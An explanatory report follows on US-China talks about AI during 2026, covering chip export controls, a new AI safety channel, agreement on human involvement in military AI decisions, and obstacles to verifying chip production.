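US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls" at the Beijing summit in May, according to Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026). Trivium concluded that Beijing no longer treated easing the controls as a top priority and would tolerate the existing ones if Washington did not suddenly tighten them. China announced a new AI dialogue after the summit. Four months later, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the governments had signed nothing on AI and that no licensed chips had shipped.

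Chinese and American teams discussed AI during wider trade consultations in September (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) listed chip export restrictions among the disputes before that month's Washington summit. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). In November, Bessent said the channel was meant to alert the other side to serious incidents, and that he also expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

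Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Ng reported that AI chips and export controls remained in dispute (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line" on chips, which may mean the presidents discussed them, but no agreement to relax controls followed. There is no public sign that production declarations came up at any of the three summits.

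Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be willing in principle to make a deal before the details of monitoring matter. Neither government has publicly expressed that willingness on chip production. But their reluctance could partly result from the disclosure problem, since a state that expects inspections to help its rival has less reason to start negotiating.

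According to the Asia Society briefing, there is also a practical obstacle in both governments, because the agencies that understand advanced AI best often lack the authority to make commitments. Over one or two years, the briefing predicts technical exchanges and limited confidence-building measures, starting with shared risks such as cyberattacks, rather than a single arms-control treaty. The presidents are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.
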